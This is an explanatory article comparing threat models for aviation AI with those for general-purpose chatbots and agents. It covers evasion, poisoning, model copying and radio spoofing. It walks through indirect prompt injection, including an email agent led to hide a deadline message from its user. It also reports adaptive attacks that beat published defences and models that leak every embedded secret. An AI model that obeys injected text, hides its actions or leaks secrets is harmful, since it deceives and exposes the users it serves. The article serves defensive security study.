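# Cybersecurity threat models for aviation AI compared with general-purpose AI

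## What is a threat model, and where does aviation use AI?

A threat model describes what an organisation wants to protect, who might attack it, what that attacker knows and can reach, which routes an attack could take, and what harm would follow. Security engineers draw one up before they choose defences, because a defence works only against a particular kind of attacker. For example, a strong server password does not stop someone from painting lines on the ground to mislead a camera-based system.

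Aviation AI means a machine-learned or other AI component used in aircraft, air traffic management, airports, flight operations or maintenance. A general-purpose AI application is a product built on a broadly capable model and open to many users and uses, such as a chatbot, a coding agent or an image service. The two may contain very similar neural networks, but their threat models differ considerably, mostly because of factors outside the network.

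### The parts of a threat model

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a reference vocabulary for attacks on machine learning. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life when the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Three of the goals come from conventional security: disabling the system, making it give wrong results, and extracting private information. For generative AI (models that produce text or images), it adds misuse, which means bypassing a developer's restrictions on a model. The attacker's knowledge ranges from "white-box", where the attacker fully knows the training data and design, to "black-box", where the attacker can at most send queries and read the answers. White-box knowledge is a strong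 assumption, useful mainly for testing a system against the worst case.

A threat model for a working system needs two further entries, the assets and the consequence, which depend on where the system is used. For example, Acubed's *Multiple Approach Flight Imagery & Data to Automate Commercial Aircraft Landings* describes Wayfinder, a camera-based landing aid under development at Airbus's innovation centre in Silicon Valley. Its network finds the runway in camera images and supplies guidance without ground equipment. It aims to be as accurate as a Category I instrument landing, in which pilots must see the runway by the time they are about 200 feet above it. A first threat model for such an aid might read as follows.

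| Part | Question | Entry for a camera landing aid |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | What needs protection? | Correct guidance to the runway, and the people who depend on it |
| Attacker's aim | What does the attacker want? | A misaligned approach, or repeated abandoned landings |
| Knowledge and access | What does the attacker know and reach? | Published research on similar networks; the ground near the airfield, but neither the aircraft nor the model |
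| Routes of attack | How does the attack get in? | The scene in front of the camera |
| Consequence | What follows if it works? | Delay and extra fuel if the crew notices; possibly an accident if nobody does |

Changing one row gives a different threat model. If the attacker works for the firm that labels the training pictures, the aim and the consequence stay the same, but patrols around the airfield no longer help, and the manufacturer has to rely on its supplier's controls instead.

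The last row also takes more thought than it would for an image classifier on a website. The network produces many estimates during an approach, which lasts minutes, so an error in a single frame may not affect the flight path. An attacker would need errors that persist in the same direction. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) makes this point about learned systems that control machinery in general, noting that early work on adversarial inputs mostly examined single predictions, whereas an attack on a physical system has to change its behaviour over time.

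### How a learned model differs from hand-written software

In hand-written software, an engineer turns each requirement into instructions. If a warning must sound when the wheels are still up below 500 feet, the engineer writes that comparison, and a reviewer can read it, test it and trace it back to the requirement. Nobody can write instructions like these for recognising a runway in rain at dusk, so developers collect labelled pictures, choose a network with perhaps millions of adjustable numbers, and run a training procedure that alters the numbers until the outputs match the labels. The network's output for a new picture depends on all those numbers together, so a reviewer learns very little by reading them.

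The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA (2026), advises other regulators to treat a model's behaviour as inseparable from its data and learning process. In *ML meets aerospace*, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) found that existing aerospace standards do not apply directly to machine learning. Data, rather than written requirements, specify what a model does, its outputs are uncertain, and inspecting its internals proves little.

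Attacks on ordinary software usually exploit a mistake that the developer can patch once it is found, but a learned model can fail on a crafted input even when its code contains no mistakes. Vassilev and colleagues point out that widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of mathematical security proof that supports much of modern cryptography, so defences tend to rely on having worked in tests, and a new attack technique may defeat them. The computers around the model also remain exposed to ordinary hacking.

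Four classes of attack on the model itself recur throughout the subject:

- *Evasion* is altering a model's input during use so that it gives a wrong output. In one well-known case, researchers altered the image of a stop sign and a vision network classified it as a speed-limit sign.
- *Poisoning* is altering training data, or a model under development, so that the model later behaves as the attacker wants. Someone with access to a picture archive might relabel taxiways as runways before training begins.
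- An *oracle attack* is querying a model and studying its answers in order to copy it or prepare another attack. A competitor might send thousands of sensor records to an engine-fault predictor and train an imitation on the replies.
- *Prompt injection* is placing text in a language model's input that the model wrongly follows as an instruction. An email might carry a line telling an office assistant to forward the whole mailbox, and the assistant does it.

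The first three terms are older than today's chatbots. NIST's *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*, a draft from 2019, listed evasion, oracle and poisoning as keywords. The 2025 edition covers oracle attacks under the heading of query access, with model extraction as the best-known kind, and discusses prompt injection separately and at length.

Each class of attack requires a certain kind of access, so the access row of a threat model largely determines which attacks are possible. Evasion requires some control over what the model receives in use, and an oracle attack requires the ability to query the model. Poisoning requires access to the training data or the model. A backdoor, which is a form of poisoning, usually also requires control over the model's input, because the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and must later show the same pattern to the finished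 model.

### Safety and security

Aviation engineers use "safety" for protection against faults and accidents and "security" for protection against deliberate acts. Low sun that blinds a landing camera is a safety problem. A person who shines a light into it on purpose is a security problem, even if the picture that reaches the network is the same. (Developers of chatbots often use "safety" more loosely, for keeping a model from producing harmful content.)

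The distinction matters because the two disciplines reason differently about likelihood. For each way a system can fail, a safety engineer sets a maximum probability per flight hour based on how bad the result would be, then shows that the design stays below it. This method works for worn parts and lightning but works poorly for an attacker, who chooses when to strike and can hit two supposedly independent units at once if they share a weakness.

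A case study by Luettig and colleagues illustrates the gap between safety engineering and security. Their neural network recognises which electrical device somebody has connected to an aircraft computer, with cabin and emergency lighting as the test application. They rate one error as catastrophic, in which the system mistakes another device for a lamp, drives it as a lamp, and may start a fire. The causes they list are failed or changed devices and software errors. They do not list a person who builds a device to pass for a lamp, because the certification process they followed assumes, in their words, "human-designed systems with good intentions". In the security literature, by contrast, Vassilev and colleagues expressly set aside inaccuracy and other flaws that cause failures without an adversary. A threat model for aviation AI therefore has to take its list of consequences from safety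 engineering and its list of attackers from security, since neither field supplies both.

### Where aviation uses AI at the end of 2026

Automation and AI are easy to confuse in this field. Garmin Autoland can land a light aircraft or small jet when the pilot cannot, and Comoglio (2026) reports in *Garmin Autoland Reaches 2,500 Aircraft Across 15 Models* that it has passed 2,500 installations. It flies a satellite-guided approach and does not need a neural network to recognise runways. An aircraft that lands itself may therefore have no learned model to evade or poison, though Autoland still depends on the satellite signal.

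Camera-based landing and taxiing systems rely on learned vision and are still at the demonstration stage. An Airbus interviewee told Imaging and Machine Vision Europe that the company's series of projects began in June 2018 with ATTOL, a demonstrator that showed an aircraft could navigate an airport environment without ground-based landing signals. In March 2021 the Swiss company Daedalean flew a neural-network landing aid in Florida with staff of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, on board. According to Future Transport-News, the flights were partly to assess the aid as a backup to other navigation systems and partly to see whether a development process designed for learned models could satisfy the FAA. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Airbus demonstrates AI-powered Vision Landing Application for future flight operations* describes a system, shown in the Netherlands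 in June 2026, that identifies runway features in real time. Certification is still unresolved, and the Airbus interviewee counted its requirements among the "relative unknowns".

Learned collision avoidance is still at the research stage. The traffic-alert equipment that airliners have carried for decades follows logic that engineers wrote by hand. Airbus (2026) includes automated anti-collision functions and safeguards against runway incursions in Optimate, a three-year research project that is due to end with an automated gate-to-gate flight on an A350 test aircraft. The company will decide only after that whether to turn the work into a product and seek certification.

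Controller support, by contrast, is already in service nationally. The FAA launched a system called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) around Washington on 21 September 2026 and announced on 10 November that it was extending it to all 22 of the country's en route control centres. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing, and flags congestion before it forms. FAA specialists in Washington study the results and send scheduling recommendations to the national command centre in Virginia, which passes them to individual facilities, where local managers accept or refuse them. Controllers still keep aircraft apart themselves. The FAA counted 180 flights that the system had helped reroute, saving an average of ten minutes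 each.

SMART supports the people who manage traffic flow, and much of its work takes place before departure. FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) presents it as a way to coordinate schedules and trajectories in advance. *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence* (Ogozalek and Pawlyk, 2026) quotes a participant in the programme as saying that the effort did not focus on "safety critical functions". In October, more than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA to suspend the first deployment until it had answered questions about safety evaluation, training and oversight. The November announcement did not address their questions about testing and training.

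Alaska Airlines also uses AI for flight planning. Its dispatchers use Flyways AI, which gathers traffic, weather and wind information and offers route options for them to choose from. OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) notes that Air Space Intelligence, which makes Flyways AI, is also the company behind SMART. An airline and the authority that manages its traffic may therefore depend on the same supplier, and both of their threat models should include that dependence.

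Predictive maintenance, which estimates from sensor records when a part is likely to fail, is in commercial use on the ground. Airlines have bought such services, including Airbus's Skywise, since the late 2010s, although EASA's September 2026 paper still lists predictive maintenance among the fields where AI is "being explored". Flight management made up 39 per cent of the applications in the 70 articles that Luettig and colleagues reviewed, predictive maintenance 34 per cent, and air traffic management only 4 per cent. Two years later, air traffic management has the most conspicuous deployment, so publication counts are a poor guide to where an attacker will find working systems.

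Language assistants for the cockpit are in research and demonstration. Airbus's Optimate includes a virtual flight assistant meant to interpret air traffic control clearances, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports demonstrations of cockpit, safety and certification systems in Cologne in September. Office tools are easier to introduce because, under EASA's approach, a tool may need no formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. An assistant that drafts a summary for an engineer to check can therefore enter use years before one that advises a pilot.

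### How much the AI may decide

EASA classifies aviation AI by how work is divided between the system and people. A Level 0 system gathers and analyses information without direct contact with a user and without any link to a decision. A Level 1 system helps people gather information, analyse it or make decisions. Level 2 covers cooperation and collaboration, where the system takes decisions or actions automatically under human oversight. A Level 3 system, which EASA calls advanced automation, may operate with limited or no human intervention. SMART and Flyways AI look like Level 1, and a fully automated gate-to-gate flight would be Level 2 or 3, depending on what the crew still does.

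Guidance on aviation AI is advancing faster than its use in aircraft. In June 2026, EASA (2026) published for comment a proposed third issue of its AI concept paper, which explores Level 3 for the first time and adds techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. In October 2024, however, EASA was aiming for shared decision-making between people and AI around 2035 and did not expect autonomous systems in commercial aviation until after 2050.

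On 15 September 2026, US Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy promised "a slow roll into the airspace", with AI that gives controllers information and leaves operational decisions to them. *Duffy: AI Will Assist, Not Replace, Air Traffic Controllers* (Ryan, 2026) reports that he also distinguished these tools from the advanced general-purpose models that have caused wider concern.

In a threat model, the human who decides is a barrier between a corrupted output and a moving aircraft, though how well that barrier works is less certain. EASA warns that people may trust a system too much or too little, and that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. A traffic manager who can compare a recommendation with independent weather information may well catch a false one, but is much less likely to do so if the only weather information available comes through the same software.

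### The comparison in brief

Aviation AI and general-purpose AI face largely the same classes of attack, but they differ in the access attackers have and the harm that results. A chatbot or coding agent accepts text from strangers by design, so attackers can reach it very easily. The usual harms are loss of private data, misuse of the model's abilities, and damage done through the accounts and tools it can operate. A landing aid or traffic-flow system does one job for a small group of trained users, and outsiders normally cannot query it at will. But it takes in radio signals, camera scenes and data from other organisations that its operator does not fully control, and its errors can affect an aircraft in flight, which cannot stop while someone investigates. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) observes that the same model error may be operationally irrelevant in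 one setting and mission-critical in another, and this dependence on setting accounts for most of the difference. The exception is the language-model assistant, which is open to hostile text in the same way as a chatbot, even when an aviation organisation uses it.

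## Which attacks threaten general-purpose AI, and which reach aviation's language-model tools?

An attacker can open an account with a general-purpose AI application under almost any name, query it repeatedly and study the answers, and can open another account if that one is lost. The input is free text, often with files, pictures and web pages, so the developer cannot specify the permitted inputs in advance as the maker of a pressure sensor can.

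The damage an attack can do depends on what the application can do besides write. A plain chatbot can disclose a secret or produce harmful text. An agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks by operating other software, can also send mail, change files and run code with its user's permissions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 62 per cent of organisations were experimenting with agents.

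Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injections in *The Attacker Moves Second*. In a jailbreak, the user works against the model's developer, usually to obtain harmful content that the developer has trained the model to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party works against the user. An airline knows who uses its internal tools and can discipline them, so jailbreaks are a smaller worry there. Prompt injection is a larger one because the attacker doesn't need an account.

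### How indirect prompt injection works

An injection is "indirect" when the hostile text is in material that the model reads while working for someone other than the attacker. Dziemian and colleagues give an example with an email assistant, roughly as follows.

1. The user asks the assistant to check for urgent emails. The assistant has permission to read messages and to mark them as read.
2. The attacker has already sent the user what looks like a marketing email, with an instruction to the assistant in its text. The attacker never touches the user's computer or the assistant itself.
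3. The application fetches the emails and adds them to the model's input, which already contains the developer's standing instructions and the user's request.
4. The model processes all of this as a single sequence of text. Its training makes it more likely to follow the user than the email, but nothing in the sequence enforces that order.
5. If the model follows the email, it requests the action and the application carries it out with the user's permissions. Here the assistant marks a message about a critical deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary.

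The user then reads a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline. Many agents log their actions, but Dziemian and colleagues note that the logs are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

Databases once had a similar weakness, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers largely solved it by sending commands and data separately. A language model has no such separation, since it reads instructions and data in the same way. Developers can mark which text to trust and train the model to respect the marks, which makes attacks less likely to succeed but doesn't rule them out.

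### How often it succeeds

To measure success rates, Dziemian and colleagues held a public competition with $40,000 in prizes. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Some agents called software tools, some wrote code, and others operated a screen with a mouse and keyboard. In most scenarios, an attempt counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it.

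The contestants succeeded against every model, 8,648 times in all. Their success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model's general ability predicted its resistance only weakly.

An attacker who can send many emails may succeed even if each has only a 0.5 per cent chance of working. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 8.5 per cent, the attacker has a better-than-even chance after 8 attempts, and at 0.5 per cent after 139. These numbers are only a rough guide, because real attempts are not independent and the published rates average over easy and hard scenarios and over contestants of very unequal skill. But successes accumulated at a fairly constant rate throughout the competition, with no sign that contestants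 were running out of attacks that worked.

The competition cannot show how often such attacks happen in ordinary use. Contestants could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew which action they had to trigger, whereas a real attacker would have to find this out first. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound, but only for single-turn attacks, because they did not test attackers who adapt to the agent's replies over a longer exchange. Developers have since replaced most of the 13 models.

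### Why filters do not fully stop it

The obvious defence is to filter out incoming text that looks like an instruction to the model. Such filters can do well against known attacks, but an attacker can keep rewording the text and testing whether it gets through. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that many test attacks use fixed tags and trigger phrases. A detector can learn to recognise that format and still miss the same request in ordinary prose.

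Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. The attacker, usually a program, wrote candidate attacks, scored the results and used the scores to write better ones. More than 500 people also attempted attacks by hand in an online competition. In the original evaluations, attacks had success rates near zero against most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12.

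Two of these defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, work by reminding the model of the user's task. Spotlighting marks the trusted text with special delimiters and tells the model to pay extra attention to it, while Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. A fixed set of attacks had a success rate as low as 1 per cent, but the automated search succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against both defences. The reminder does not help against a common attack that presents the attacker's task as a step the user's task requires.

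These percentages are far above the competition's 8.5 per cent because Nasr and colleagues report how often an attacker succeeds on a test case after a long search, while Dziemian and colleagues count single attempts. The success rate after a long search is the relevant figure for an airline that wants to know whether a determined attacker would eventually get through.

*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) reports similar results for three existing defences. An automated attacker succeeded 94 to 99 per cent of the time against them, compared with 100 per cent with no defence. DataFilter removes injected instructions from data before the main model reads it, and hand-written attacks succeeded against it less than 1 per cent of the time. That figure is not comparable with the others, because the filter's designers wrote the attacks and used a different test set. An attacker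 can also aim text directly at the filter, because it is a language model too.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that improving a single detector brings diminishing returns, partly because attacks in an earlier study bypassed eight defences more than half the time. Defences that last tend to use something the attacker cannot easily change, such as where a text came from.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds and made more than 20,000 attacks on nine defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held was ordinary application code that checked each response before the user received it, which let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. The test favoured this method because the testers had embedded the secrets themselves, and a program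 can search for text it already has on file. It is much harder to write a program that recognises a bad recommendation or a missing warning.

Application code can also restrict which actions an agent can take. Whatever the model outputs, the code can block a payment above a set amount or hold an email to a new address until a person confirms it. These restrictions limit the damage from an injection but don't prevent the injection itself.

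### Jailbreaks, leaks, copied models and plug-ins

Jailbreaks are hard to filter for much the same reason. RPO, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, adds protective text that its designers optimise against known jailbreaks. New attacks from two automated methods beat it in 98 and 96 per cent of cases. Jailbreaks usually harm the public, for example when a user extracts help with a weapon, and the application may keep working normally.

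A language-model application can leak its hidden instructions, another user's documents, or passages from its training data. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with their default safety settings. All three models leaked every embedded secret, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 did so within ten rounds. Developers should therefore assume that a user can eventually read anything in the model's input, and keep passwords out of it.

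An attacker who copies a model through an oracle attack can practise on the copy in private. For prompt injection, an attacker may be able to practise on a different model instead. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and across several model families. However, they also collected 95 successful attacks on Alibaba's Qwen model that worked on none of the closed commercial models.

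Plug-ins are add-ons that connect a model to another service, such as a calendar or a parts database. A malicious plug-in can read whatever the model sends it. It can also return hostile text, so its author can attempt prompt injection whenever the model uses it. Users sometimes install plug-ins without the checks that an IT department applies to other software.

### The catalogues: OWASP, ATLAS and NIST

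The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a ranked list of ten risks for language-model applications, to help developers decide what to fix first. It released the current edition on 4 August 2026. SC Media gives the order:

1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency (the model has more tools or permissions than its task needs)
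4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption (for example, an attacker runs up computing costs)
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in the index that an application searches for relevant documents)
10. Improper output handling (other software accepts the model's output unchecked)

The categories are the same as in the 2025 edition, but excessive agency has climbed to third place as developers connect models to more tools, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. Model theft dropped off the list in 2025. OWASP also keeps a separate list for autonomous agents, first released in December 2025. The LLM ranking reflects practitioners' judgement more than a count of attacks. Prompt injection came first although relatively few recorded incidents involve it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection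 Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a knowledge base of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. It helps security teams work out how an attack would proceed step by step, and Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, suggests it as a shared vocabulary for threat modelling. The September 2025 release contained 66 techniques and 33 case studies. With that release, MITRE also began to grade the evidence for each technique, according to its *Updates* (2025). "Feasible", for example, means that a technique has worked in a research setting.

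In February, MITRE (2026) used ATLAS to map attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without continuous human oversight, and to identify the techniques attackers depend on most. In May, MITRE (2026) described playbooks that defenders can use to rehearse attacks on their own systems. The first scenarios included prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot.

The catalogue to use for definitions is AI 100-2, the NIST vocabulary by Vassilev and colleagues. It covers attacks on both predictive and generative AI, according to CADE's *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits*. An airline would need the predictive part for a runway detector and the generative part for a maintenance chatbot. None of the three catalogues shows how much a given attack would affect a flight.

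### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in an attack that went through one of the company's own AI tools. The FBI attributes the theft to a North Korean group called TraderTraitor, but North Korea denies it (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*).

*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes at length from the findings Binance published on 3 November. In June, an engineer on Binance's wallet team clicked on a malicious advertisement and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a common tool for installing software on Macs. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but by then the attackers knew who worked on the wallets. In September, a bogus recruiter persuaded a second engineer to download a coding assignment containing malware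 onto a work computer.

On 20 October the attackers used that second engineer's computer to access an internal AI tool, and through it compromised the machines of two more employees, including the engineer from June. On 29 October they used a software deployment credential held on the June engineer's new machine to run a malicious script. Within four minutes they had moved 233 million units of the currency XRP out of Binance's wallets, along with large sums in other currencies.

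Commentators disagree about AI's role in the Binance theft. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft*, reports Eric Schiffer's warning that the theft signalled a coming wave of AI hacking. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, blames staff who let AI write their code, because the engineer in June had been trying to install an AI coding tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, considers the fake recruiter, the malicious file and the stolen credentials all conventional, saying that "None of it required a model". Segal thinks the attack was new because the victim had an AI tool for the attackers to use.

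Segal's reading fits the published facts best. Schiffer's warning came on 30 October, four days before Binance released its findings, and the attack steps Binance describes do not require the attackers to use AI. Landymore's explanation rests on an infection that Binance caught, although the infection did expose the team. Muncaster quotes Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra, who emphasizes controls over what employees can download and run on company laptops, which is compatible with Segal's view.

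Muncaster does not explain what the attackers did with the AI tool. They may have fed it hostile text, which would be prompt injection. Or they may have used it just as the engineer could, relying on the permissions it already had. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests that the tool could reach more than it should have. If so, the case belongs under excessive agency and does not prove that prompt injection causes billion-dollar losses.

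### Aviation's language assistants

Airlines have begun to try large language models (LLMs) in maintenance. The agenda that EASA (2025) published for its AI Days in Cologne in August 2025 includes Lufthansa Group's "Investigation of an LLM-based troubleshooting assistant", under a partnership contract with the agency. The agenda does not describe how the assistant works or how Lufthansa protects it. Such a tool would probably read a fault report, the aircraft's repair history and the manuals, then suggest likely causes for a mechanic to check.

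The evidence that such a tool is open to attack is indirect. Dziemian and colleagues tested tool-using agents in e-commerce, healthcare, finance, home automation and software development, but not in aviation. Prompt injection does not depend on the subject of the text, so an assistant that reads fault reports should be vulnerable in principle. We can only conjecture whether an attacker could get hostile text to the assistant, and whether that would make an aircraft less safe. The answers depend largely on who writes the text that the model reads.

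Notices to pilots, known as NOTAMs, warn of closed runways, broken landing aids and similar hazards. A crew may receive dozens for one flight, so a model that picks out the important ones would save time. Outsiders cannot normally publish a notice, so an attacker would need an account at an organisation that submits them, or access to the airline's own copy. As in the email example, the attack could make the model leave out the one item that mattered, and a pilot reading the shortened list would have no particular reason to look for it.

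Technical logs are easier for some people to reach, because pilots and mechanics describe defects in free text and outside repair firms add their own entries. An attacker with that access could also falsify the record directly, so prompt injection may add little for that aircraft. It would add more if the assistant searched a whole fleet's records, because one malicious entry could then affect answers about other aircraft. Injected text would be unusually hard to filter out because maintenance text consists largely of instructions ("replace the valve before next flight"), so a detector cannot treat an instruction as suspicious in itself.

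Controllers give clearances by voice or as text messages, mostly in standard phrases. A false clearance is dangerous whether a pilot or a model reads it, and spoofing text messages to aircraft mainly exploits a weakness in the radio link. A language model such as the virtual assistant in Airbus's Optimate project could add a risk if one message changed how it handled later ones. Standard phrases give an attacker little room to do this, and ordinary software could reject messages in an unexpected format before they reach the model, though free-text messages would need more care.

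Passenger chatbots face all the threats that other public chatbots do, including anonymous users who can attempt attacks an unlimited number of times. The damage should be limited to commercial harm as long as the chatbot shares no accounts or data with the systems that run flights.

The Binance theft suggests another route into an airline that may not require injection. If a maintenance assistant can open work orders or reserve parts, an attacker who takes over a mechanic's computer may be able to do the same. An assistant that can only read and suggest is much safer in this respect, and an airline can add permissions one at a time.

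Aviation tools have an advantage over general chatbots because their tasks are narrow enough for ordinary code to check some of the results. A program can confirm that every notice in the input also appears in the summary, or that a suggested part exists in the approved catalogue for that aircraft. The output check that let no secrets through works on the same principle. Checking the summary this way would catch a missing notice but not one that the model included but softened, so crews would still need the original text close at hand.

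### What hardly applies to a closed, fixed airborne model

In this example, a developer freezes a runway detector's parameters before certification. The detector receives camera images and returns positions in those images. It has no text input, public accounts or tools, so several of the main threats to a chatbot do not apply to it. The entries below for the two aviation systems are inferences from their design, not test results.

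| Threat | Public chatbot or agent | Airline's internal language assistant | Closed, fixed runway detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | Shown repeatedly in tests | Plausible wherever other people write the text it reads | Hardly applies, as the model does not follow instructions |
| Jailbreaks and misuse | Open to any user | Limited, as the employer knows the users | Hardly applies, as there is no forbidden content to obtain |
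| Data leakage | Private conversations and hidden instructions | Maintenance records and confidential flight data | Small, as the output is only a set of positions |
| Model copying | Through ordinary queries | Through a staff account | Requires a unit to test on the ground |
| Compromised plug-ins | Common route, since users add their own | Depends on what the airline connects | No plug-ins, though suppliers and updates still matter |
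| Exhaustion by mass queries | Familiar problem | Unlikely from outside | Hardly applies |

Restricting a model's inputs protects against these threats more than freezing its parameters does. Freezing the parameters prevents a model from learning bad behaviour after approval, but prompt injection works through the input and doesn't change the parameters. A frozen language model in the cockpit would still be exposed if it read text from outside. A vision model would not become vulnerable to prompt injection even if its developer retrained it every month.

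Copying is the least certain entry. An attacker who obtained a unit from a scrapped aircraft could run it on a bench and query it without limit if the manufacturer had not locked it. The copy would mainly help the attacker prepare an evasion attack, by testing altered runway scenes in private before placing one in front of a real aircraft. It would be of little use for producing text or stealing data.

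## How can false radio and navigation signals mislead an aviation model?

Many aviation models that an attacker cannot reach with a prompt still take in data by radio, and anyone with a suitable transmitter can send false data on the same frequency. The receiver works as designed and passes the false data to whatever software uses it, so the attacker doesn't need to break into a computer or steal a password.

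The underlying weakness is that most aviation radio links lack authentication, proof of who sent a message and that nobody has changed it on the way. A bank's website proves its identity with a cryptographic key before a browser shows its pages, but an aviation receiver on one of these links accepts any message in the right format. Transmitters were once costly and specialised, which gave the links some protection. Ngamboé, Marrocco and colleagues point out in *New Machine Learning Approaches for Intrusion Detection in ADS-B* (2025) that software-defined radios, in which a program does work that circuits used to do, are now affordable and widely available.

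Adding authentication is slow because aircraft and ground stations worldwide must use compatible message formats. A secure format would have to coexist with the old one for years, during which an attacker could pose as an aircraft that had not yet upgraded.

### What each link carries

Operators rarely publish the inputs of their models, so the table's entries on models and effects are inferences from what each link carries.

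| Link | What it carries | Models that could use it | What a false value could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast) | Each aircraft's own identity, position, altitude and speed | Traffic-flow forecasts, arrival-time predictors, conflict detectors | Add an aircraft that does not exist, or displace a real one |
| GNSS (global navigation satellite systems, such as GPS) | Timed signals from which a receiver calculates its position and the time | Navigation and landing aids that combine satellite data with other sensors | Shift the aircraft's calculated position |
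| ACARS (Aircraft Communications Addressing and Reporting System) | Text messages between an aircraft and the ground, including flight plans and maintenance reports | Fault predictors, route planners, language assistants | Invent or hide a fault, or lead to a poor route |
| CPDLC (Controller Pilot Data Link Communications) | Clearances and requests, as text | Cockpit assistants, predictors of an aircraft's path | Make the model expect the wrong route or altitude |
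| Transponder replies | Identity and altitude, in answer to a radio query | Collision avoidance, radar tracking | Create a false aircraft nearby |

The effect of a false value depends partly on how much other data the model has. The FAA's SMART draws on so many data streams that one invented aircraft would hardly change its forecast for a region. Dozens near a busy crossing point might make the airspace look full and cause needless delays. A conflict detector, which warns controllers when two aircraft are on course to come too close, is more sensitive. One invented track can set off a false warning, and one displaced track can hide a real conflict.

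ACARS messages can reach the flight management system, the computer that stores an aircraft's route and helps guide the aircraft along it. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (Ghazanfari, Sharifi and colleagues, 2026) lists forged ACARS messages and false satellite signals among the threats to that computer. It also lists AI imitations of a controller's voice, because voice radio has no authentication either. Speech-recognition software that transcribes clearances would transcribe a cloned voice as accurately as a real one.

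An aircraft normally gets the position it broadcasts over ADS-B from its own satellite receiver. If somebody spoofs the satellite signal, the aircraft broadcasts a false position, and every model that uses its ADS-B messages receives the error. A cryptographic signature on the message would not help, because the aircraft itself would have signed the false position.

### A plausible fact, not a strange prompt

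A forged radio message can mislead a model by reporting what looks like ordinary traffic, such as an aircraft flying at 450 knots at 34,000 feet. Unlike a prompt injection, it does not need to pass for an instruction. The model may process the report correctly, but its output is still wrong because no such aircraft is there.

Sending a false message still counts as evasion, but the attacker does not have to find a flaw in the model or even know which model the operator uses. A larger, more accurate model would make the same mistake if it received only the same message. The operator needs information from outside the message, such as where the signal came from or what another sensor measured.

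An aviation model has an advantage over a chatbot in detecting false inputs, because an aircraft has an actual position that somebody can measure, and it can't jump ten miles in a second. A chatbot that reads an email has no comparable way to check it, since no instrument can measure whether the email is honest.

### How common interference is, and what the FAA can detect

Interference with satellite navigation is already routine in some regions. The signals are very weak by the time they reach an aircraft, so a much closer transmitter can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them (spoofing). Jamming usually leaves a gap that a crew or a program can notice. Spoofing is more dangerous for a model because the receiver keeps supplying a position and nothing appears to be missing.

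The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, recorded 36,253 interference events from January 2023 to September 2024, according to EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows*. A separate workgroup estimated that spoofing affected 41,000 flights in a single month. The two figures probably count different things, since ICAO's total averages only about 1,700 events a month and one event can affect many flights.

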